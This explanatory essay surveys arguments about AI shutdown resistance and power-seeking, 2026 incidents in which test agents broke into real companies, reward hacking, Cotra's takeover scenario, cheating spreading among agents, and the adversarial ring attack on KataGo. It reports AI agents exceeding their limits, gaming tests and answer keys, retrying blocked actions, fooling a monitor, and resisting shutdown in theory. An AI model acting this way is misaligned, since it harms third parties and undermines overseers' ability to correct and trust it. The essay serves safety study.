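Even a machine with a harmless goal could have a reason to resist shutdown. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these behaviors drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if people turn it off, so it would try to stop them. It would also try to copy itself to other computers and take resources so that it could play more or better chess.

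Bostrom generalised the point in his instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. Even a modest final goal might not limit the resources an agent uses. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on using resources to check that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it cared about.

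Bostrom also listed exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have no need to protect any particular copy. An agent that lacks efficient technology, or has rivals as strong as itself, may gain too little from gathering resources to justify the effort. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* has since disputed one item on his list of instrumental goals, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

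The claim that an agent has a reason to survive is harder to dispute, at least when the agent must be around to achieve a future goal. As Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The open question is whether a different kind of goal would change this conclusion.

### The game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that would have a reason to keep its off switch. It aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person, for example by disabling the switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can propose the plan and wait while the person decides whether to let the plan go ahead or switch the machine off.

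Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability p and −10 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. The person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. The expected values are then

acting = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

waiting = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

If p is at least one half, acting is at least as good as switching off, so the machine only has to compare acting with waiting. Waiting is better if e is less than 1 − p. (If p is below one half, the machine's best alternative is to switch itself off, and waiting is better if e is less than p.)

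| Chance the plan is good (p) | Value of acting | Value of waiting, person never errs | Value of waiting, person errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 8.99 | 0.1% |

A perfectly rational person allows every good plan and stops every bad one, so a machine that waits for that person's decision can't do worse than one that acts on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds whatever the machine believes about the plan's value. If it thinks the plan could be good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the off switch alone.

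The benefit of waiting comes entirely from the bad plans that the person stops. In this example it is worth 10(1 − p), so it shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that its plan is good. The cost comes from the good plans that the person stops by mistake, and there are more of these as p rises. Out of 100 plans at p = 0.95, a person who errs 10% of the time would stop four or five of the five bad ones and nine or ten of the 95 good ones, so a machine that wants the best for that person would disable the switch.

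If e is one half, the person's decision carries no information about the plan. Waiting is then worth exactly half as much as acting, because the person will stop the plan half the time whether it is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car can be nearly certain what to do, and the toddler's judgment is poor, so nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

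The thresholds also depend on the stakes. Suppose a bad plan is worth −1,000 instead of −10. At p = 0.95, acting is worth 9.5 − 50, or −40.5. Waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time is worth about 6.5. If the person were too unreliable, the machine would switch itself off. So a machine that takes a small chance of disaster seriously has a strong reason to defer even when it is fairly sure of its plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would strengthen that reason. The assumption is plausible for decisions people understand, but a superintelligence might propose plans whose dangers nobody could see.

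The original formulas for human error assume that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that the human's mistakes follow one particular pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that five statistics always determine the machine's choice. The basic trade-off therefore doesn't depend on the original assumptions.

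### Whether the uncertainty would last

The game makes safety depend on the machine's doubt about what people want, and a capable machine would be good at reducing that doubt. Suppose it starts at p = 0.6 and consults a source of evidence about the person's wishes that is right 90% of the time. If the evidence favours the plan, p rises to 0.93, and the human error rate the machine will tolerate falls from 40% to 7%. A second independent source with the same result raises p to 0.99 and lowers the tolerance to under 1%.

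Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the person's decision is the only new information the machine can get. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, study the person's wishes by other means, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) notes that other researchers have found new incentives to avoid shutdown when the game has several rounds. It also examines games in which one side knows things that the other doesn't. A perfectly rational person may then switch off a good plan out of ignorance, and the machine may know that the person is doing so.

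Some doubt may well remain, because people's wishes change and old evidence goes out of date. People also often have no settled wish about something until they face it, and a superintelligence would presumably propose many things nobody had faced before. Each new kind of plan could lower p again.

Losing doubt is also harmless if the machine's confidence is justified. A machine that is right 95% of the time does better by the person's own standards than a person who is right 90% of the time. Confidence is dangerous when it is unjustified. If none of the possibilities the machine considers matches what people want, more evidence may only make it surer of the least bad of its wrong answers. It would then ignore the switch in the very cases for which people installed it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) identifies the same weakness in a machine that is too certain and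 knows the person is irrational.

Designers could build in more doubt than the evidence supports, but the machine would then sometimes wait when acting would be better. If the true p is 0.95 and the person errs 10% of the time, a machine designed to believe p is 0.6 will wait and earn 8.5 on average, when it could have earned 9 by acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from. A company whose customers complain about interruptions would be under pressure to remove the extra doubt.

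More fundamentally, the game assumes that the machine aims to serve the person. Omohundro's chess robot has no such aim, so a person's decision to switch it off would give it no reason to stop, however unsure it was about what people want. The game therefore refutes the claim that every capable agent must resist correction, but developers still have to give the machine the right aim.

### What the power-seeking theorems count

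If developers fail at that task and the machine ends up with some other aim, it would help to know how many possible aims favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about this for agents that maximise a reward function, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in.

Consider a simple example in which a world has three final states: off, A and B. The agent first chooses between switching off for good and carrying on, and if it carries on, it can settle in either A or B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and off gets the 3 in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that cares about long-run reward should carry on. If the agent could settle in any of 1,000 states besides off, switching off would be best in only about one arrangement in a thousand.

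The theorems extend this to much more complicated worlds. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options the other choice leads to, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first choice as the second. This is what Turner and colleagues mean by "most" reward functions. They define power as how well an agent can expect to do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions and excluding the reward for its current state. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a permanent off state has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts in the long run, though hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

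These results count against the claim that only a machine with human-like instincts would mind being off. But the theorems apply to agents that behave optimally in finite worlds that they can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues say they don't yet understand when agents that seek power in this sense would disempower others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement of optimal behaviour. It shows that the tendency to seek power appears in many kinds of decision-maker that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function.

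Thorstad objects that counting reward functions doesn't predict behaviour. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 9,000 states and there are 1,000 states elsewhere, entering Dreamland is best in 90% of the arrangements of rewards. By the logic of the theorems, designers could make a machine safe by adding more states to Dreamland. A defender could answer that the number of Dreamland states shouldn't matter because any sensible agent would value them all about equally, but then the number of states outside the off state shouldn't matter either.

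This is a strong objection to treating "most reward functions" as "most AI systems", because training doesn't pick reward functions at random. Thorstad makes a similar criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it perform perfectly in training. On that assumption, learning not to steal garden snakes would not make an agent any less likely to steal an albino snake if it had never seen one in training. Real systems generalise far better than that, though they could also generalise the habit of finishing a task regardless of the consequences.

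In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence by supposing that an agent's desires are random. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, Gallow found three biases. The first favours acts that leave less to chance. The average value of several possible outcomes tends to be middling, so a sure outcome is more likely to be the best (or the worst) of many options. The second favours keeping one's present desires. The third, which agrees with Turner and colleagues' results, favours acts that allow more choices later. Gallow found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases give at best weak support for the view that superintelligence would probably bring catastrophe.

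Thorstad adds that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system might likewise have several goals, some of which count against harming people. Defenders of step 5 therefore have to show that the system would care too little about people to hold back, and the theorems do not address this.

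### Thornley's theorem and his remedy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley studied agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the result. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. If the agent's prospects are worth u when nobody presses the button and v when somebody does, and the chance of a press is q, the expected value is

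u − q(u − v)

Suppose the agent expects a value u of 10 if the button isn't pressed and a value v of 4 if it is, and can set the chance of a press, q, to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The expected values are 9.4, 7 and 4.6, so it chooses 0.1. If v were larger than u, it would press the button itself. It leaves the button alone only if u and v are exactly equal, and any small change in either one would give it a reason to interfere.

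Thornley's theorem proves this from six assumptions that are weaker than maximising expected value.

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. If it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
4. Moving probability between prospects it likes equally makes no difference to it.
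5. It plans by working backwards from its own later choices.
6. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Thorstad's main criticism is that people would normally ask the agent to stop, and that the request would change the situation. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 0.1% chance of ending in disaster. It also thinks people would urgently tell it to stop in 90% of the cases that were heading for disaster and in 1% of the others. Once they have told it to stop, the chance of disaster is

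(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.08

An 80-fold rise could easily make stopping the better choice. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which doesn't violate any of Thornley's assumptions. An agent that cares about respecting people's requests would violate the sixth assumption, because it would object to tampering with the button after people had asked it to stop.

Both replies work only if the agent already cares about the disaster or about people's wishes. Thornley argues that it is hard to create an agent that always does what we want. Thorstad answers that an agent would have to fail far more badly than that to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. He notes that his dog often disobeys him but "will not eat me". The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because people bred dogs for thousands of years to live with them, and a dog that attacked its owner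 would still be less capable than the owner.

Thornley's remedy is to give the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. If two possible runs both last an hour, it prefers the one in which it achieves more. If one lasts an hour and the other a day, it has no preference between them. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, which is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between a long run and each of two short runs, it would have to be indifferent between the two short runs as well, but it prefers a short run with two coins to a short run with one. Such an agent has nothing to gain from resisting shutdown merely to last longer, and if it lost a coin by resisting, it would end up with less whatever the length of the run.

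According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in this way in small grid worlds, where an agent could collect coins and press a button that made the game longer. They rewarded the agents for doing well at each game length and for choosing each length equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

The drawback is that running longer is often useful. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent would always choose the long game. An agent that chose at random would average 50.5 coins and still get the top score from Cullen and colleagues, who compare its result with the best possible one for each length. They acknowledge that this score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thorstad regards this as a large loss to accept for a safety measure that nobody has shown to be necessary. The size of the loss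 depends on the task, since some tasks give the agent little opportunity to affect how long it runs. Results from grid worlds are also weak evidence about whether the same training would work on a language model that runs a company's software.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the off-switch game. In the paper's model, every action has a separate part that specifies whether the machine shuts down. The machine's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other.

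### What the undecidability proof leaves open

The computer scientists Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that no design could guarantee safety. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program that any computer can run, on an input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require people to predict what an arbitrary program will do, which is impossible in general.

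No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever hurt people. This follows from Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed, and someone added a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program. The new program would do harm if and only if the original one stopped. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any such program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible.

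The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. For example, no checker can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever print the letter "a", but a program that just prints "7" and stops clearly won't. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would not let a dangerous one through.

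The proof also has little to do with superintelligence. It applies equally to stupid programs, because it relies on the variety of possible programs and not on how clever they are. It requires programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. If people cut the power after an hour, the program stops. A computer with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat an earlier state, so a checker could in principle find out which, although for any real computer this would take far too long.

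Containment could also work by limiting what a machine can reach, which doesn't require predicting everything it will do. Whether such limits would hold against a superintelligence depends on the engineering and on how well people maintain them. The cautious checker faces a more practical obstacle than Turing's theorem, because it would need a precise definition of harm and a way to prove things about a neural network with billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand.

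## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own security tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. By 9 September, it had disclosed four such incidents. These incidents are the best evidence so far on whether real agents resist correction, as step 5 predicts they will.

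### The four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. In September, Anthropic described the fourth and published a much longer study of why the models behaved as they did.

All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the test machines connected, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. The prompt also didn't say which systems were off limits. The models ran without the filters against hacking that Anthropic adds to its public products, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

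| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its allowance of tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and took user data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
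| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It concluded that the company was real and stopped |

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). At the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The model was again Mythos 5, but Anthropic's *Improving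 our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers had given it internet access on purpose, so a wrongly connected machine can't explain that incident.

### Mistaken or reckless

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models that nothing was real, and they had acted as if that were true. In September it largely withdrew this explanation, mainly because of what it had learned about Mythos 5.

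Early in its run, Mythos 5 considered what publishing the software would mean on the real internet and wrote that it would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. To test how much this belief mattered, Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from just before it committed to the plan and varied the evidence it saw. When there were signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, whatever the evidence. It abandoned the original plan in every run only when a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

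Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the computer outputs one at a time judged 79% of them to come from real systems, while the model had clearly identified such evidence in only 1% of its steps during the run. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers asked the copies directly and the copies hadn't read the instruction that there was no internet access.

Opus 4.7 made a different error. It wrote that the company was real but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When the researchers interrupted replays of the attack to ask whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from 69% to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut that share to zero.

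Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done and no goal beyond the exercise. The company was investigating its own products, but it has given METR access to the records for an independent investigation. The finding about hiding is slightly weakened by another of Anthropic's results, in which Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise.

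### Disregard for limits, but little resistance

The models pursued what people had asked for but disregarded an unwritten part of the request, which was to leave real people alone. Such behavior can be dangerous even when a model has no secret ambition. Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed for a security exercise. Getting the money was an instrumental goal of the kind Bostrom described. None of this suggests that the models had lasting aims of their own.

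There is even less evidence that the agents resisted correction. The version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it from stopping.

The replays are a better test of Thorstad's expectation that an agent would heed an emphatic warning. When a message reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. When it took three more steps between the reminder and the harmful act, it stopped in only 40%, so the expectation held only when the warning was recent. In other replays, the researchers applied the software that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, and Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying a slightly different version of the action. That is the closest any of these models came to resisting. It looks more like persistence at a task than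 self-protection, but nobody tried to shut down any of these agents during the real attacks, so the incidents don't show how they would have reacted.

### How training can reward the wrong thing

Developers reward what they can score, which may differ from what they want. Exploiting this gap to earn a high score is called reward hacking, or reward gaming.

Suppose a programming exercise contains a faulty test that no correct solution can pass, and a model makes 16 attempts. Fifteen honest attempts fail, and one passes by tricking the test. Training with the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero would then make the model more likely to cheat and less likely to fail honestly, though the developer wanted the opposite.

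Punishing the cheats that people catch helps only up to a point. If an undetected cheat earns 1, a detected one costs c, an honest failure earns 0 and the chance of detection is d, the expected reward for cheating is

(1 − d) − d × c

Cheating is worthwhile when d, the share of cheats that people catch, is below 1/(1 + c), where c is the penalty. That threshold is half for a penalty of 1 and a tenth for a penalty of 9. A heavier penalty still leaves a reward for cheats that people very rarely catch.

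The UK AI Security Institute describes a security test that was accidentally impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. Anthropic found that the intended solution was unavailable in some of Mythos 5's training tasks, and that the model had responded by guessing passwords or inventing data. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. This became rarer as training went on, so training was not simply teaching the model to do it. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause.

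The best evidence that reward hacking can spread to more serious misbehaviour comes from a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks that encourage reward hacking. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, that version attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight models with ordinary training did.

Commercial pressure also played a part. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It gave the first some impossible tasks and rewarded it only for accepting failure on them. It gave the second none of these tasks and also penalised it for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

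### Cotra's path from training to takeover

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) uses an imaginary model called Alex to describe how this kind of training could end in an AI takeover.

1. A company trains Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, and rewards it when people or automatic measures rate the results highly.
2. Alex comes to understand the world well and to make creative long-term plans.
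3. Alex also learns how its own training works, including what the people who rate it believe and overlook.
4. Those people make mistakes, so Alex sometimes earns more by deceiving them than by being honest. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever scores best, which Cotra calls "playing the training game". As long as people can check the results, this looks like good behaviour.
5. The company puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on research. They change the world faster than people can follow, until taking control would bring more reward than continuing to obey. If Alex wants something other than reward, control would help with that too.

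Cotra assumed that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this method of training keeps working at larger scales, and that companies take only basic precautions against takeover. Cotra concluded that a takeover was more likely than not under these assumptions. Cotra didn't believe the first and third were necessarily true, but used them to find out what would happen if nobody made a special effort.

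Cotra argues that even if Alex turned out to be kind, it would behave the same in training as a model with quite different goals, because a kind model would also have to play the training game to keep its score up. Punishing a failed takeover attempt might not help either, because it could teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity. In the formula above, a successful takeover reduces d to zero, since nobody is left who can lower the score, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

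The argument is weakest where it moves from "these goals earn the same reward" to "a kind goal is unlikely". Training might still favour some of these goals over others. Cotra accepts this but thinks it would be rash to rely on it.

Developers now do roughly what the first two steps describe, and there are small-scale signs of the next two. By late in Mythos 5's training, an automatic check was flagging about 2% of episodes because the model had argued its way around a constraint. In 42% of the episodes flagged during training, it had reasoned that the tests wouldn't detect this. In another 16%, it had guessed at the answer key. In one of these, a very small-scale example of the training game, it worked out that the answer was 7 but gave 6 because it thought the key probably listed 6.

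The break-ins do not fit Cotra's account well. A model that was good at looking safe would be unlikely to attack a real company during a test and leave pages of reasoning about it in the company's records. Current models may have no strategy of looking safe, or any that do may not have been caught. Cotra expected optimists and pessimists to be able to cite the same evidence for years.

### Cheating among agents

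Cotra's argument is about habits a model acquires in training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Their instructions were not to trick the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. In the first experiment, 7% of the agents that worked alone cheated.

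Vaid then put agents into teams that shared a record of each member's code. When the record contained a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The teammates had produced these cheats themselves, so part of the gap may be because some problems were more likely to lead any agent to cheat. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the cheats. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 17% to 58% in another.

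The largest experiments used 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Vaid planted one cheater in each network and marked nothing as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

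The models' parameters did not change, so a model that is honest when tested alone may behave very differently in a team. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such tests, but it is also evidence against the models having a lasting aim. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the habit did not carry over to the new conversation.

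Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The experiments covered only programming, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, so the percentages may not apply to other work or other models.

### The case that alignment will be easy

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, according to a critical response, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). They argue that people have far more control over an AI system than over another person. Developers can read and adjust every parameter of a model, which nobody can do with a brain, and they can repeat an experiment on it as often as they like. Human values also appear throughout the text that models learn from. Belrose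 and Pope therefore expect a model to absorb those values well before it could destroy civilisation.

Pope has also argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable in many fields and departs from human values. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that an essay on the subject won Pope the $50,000 first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

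While investigating the four incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious, so behaviour this bad is rare in its tests and training. Its researchers could also restart a model partway through an attack with one sentence changed, to see what difference the change made. Training also reduced the faults. On simulated coding tasks that could not be finished without crossing a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, the later Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic thinks current methods can probably fix these particular faults.

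*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, another reply to the essay, answers that nobody doubted that an AI system could work out what people want. The doubt was about whether it would act on that knowledge. Mythos 5, for example, correctly wrote that publishing the software would be wrong, then talked itself into publishing it. But in Vaid's experiments, where cheating was the only way to pass, Opus 5.5 kept to the rule every time. Models can therefore learn to act on norms, although this depends on how developers train them.

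Being able to read every parameter of a model is also of limited use. Anthropic's tools for interpreting Mythos 5's internal state gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal representations, and one of the tools sometimes produces false explanations.

The newer models still have this fault to some degree. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because another AI system steered each run to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after saying, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

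### Systems that outdo their evaluators

All of these corrections relied on people recognising the fault. Anthropic's researchers knew that attacking a real company was wrong, and they could confirm from the records that it had happened. If a system proposes a drug or a business strategy that no expert can judge, its score depends on how good the proposal looks, and people are less likely to detect a bad one.

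Detection was already slow in 2026. Anthropic did not find Opus 4.6's January attack until August. It initially reached two of the victims of the other three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. One of its automated monitors, itself an AI model, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which persuaded it that everything was simulated, and about 50% when it could not. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December paper from UK AISI, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

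Defenders can reply that evaluators will improve too, because people will have AI systems to help them check. Vaid's reviewer is an encouraging example because it caught all but one of the cheats, but it was judging code from the same model on problems with a known fault. It is still an open question whether a weaker system could do as well against a much stronger one, and Anthropic's agents were studying that problem in their supervision experiment.

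A more capable system would also be less likely to mistake real systems for part of a test, as the models in these incidents did. This would make it safer if it is careful whenever it thinks the stakes are real, but if it is careful mainly when it thinks people are watching, its test results would become less informative as it improved. Giving such a system a real opportunity to take over would settle the matter, but Cotra points out that nobody can safely run that experiment.

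## KataGo: a superhuman Go program with a weakness people can exploit

Step 6 of the argument is that the more capable side wins a conflict. KataGo, an open-source Go program trained by much the same method as AlphaZero, does not fit this claim well. It is far stronger than any human player, yet it has lost thousands of games to a program that amateurs can beat.

### The ring attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once and a lone stone in either would have no liberties. The game ends when both players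 pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to attack KataGo. They adapted AlphaZero's method by having the attacker play against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it looked ahead it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It could query that network on any position but could not read its parameters. An untrained attacker would lose every game to the finished KataGo and learn little, so it started against early versions from KataGo's published training history. Once it was winning often enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to versions that searched more deeply.

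The attacker first learned to get KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. The researchers changed KataGo's code to forbid early passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the new attack works. The attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo's surrounding stones join in a ring, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the empty points next to its stones. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but its network wrongly rates the ring as safe. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before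 it loses the ring.

The patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games when it played without search. The unpatched version lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million simulations and 72% of 50 with ten million, though with so few games the true rate for ten million could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Deeper search helps, but ten million simulations take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

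The attacker loses to amateurs, but its 97.3% score against KataGo would make it about 620 points stronger than KataGo by the Elo formula. A single scale of strength such as Elo works only if a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones. Here the amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. With that lead, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

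Playing well against KataGo achieves much less than exploiting its weakness. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. But it was Shin who started with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He won the second game by 4.5 points after a long opening sequence that left less of the board to fight over.

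### Why self-play missed it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, explained the weakness in the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. They also have an enormous number of variants, depending on the size of the ring, the state of the group inside and the liberties of every nearby group. What KataGo learns from ordinary fights between groups doesn't carry over well to rings.

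Training based on average results gives little reward for correcting such a flaw. Suppose the flaw turned an even game into a certain loss once in 10,000 games. Correcting it would raise the average score by 0.00005, or about 0.03 Elo points. But an opponent who can bring about the same position in every game would win nearly every time. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training evidently stopped well short of that.

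### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with rings as the starting point for a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023 the original attacker hardly ever won. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 simulations.

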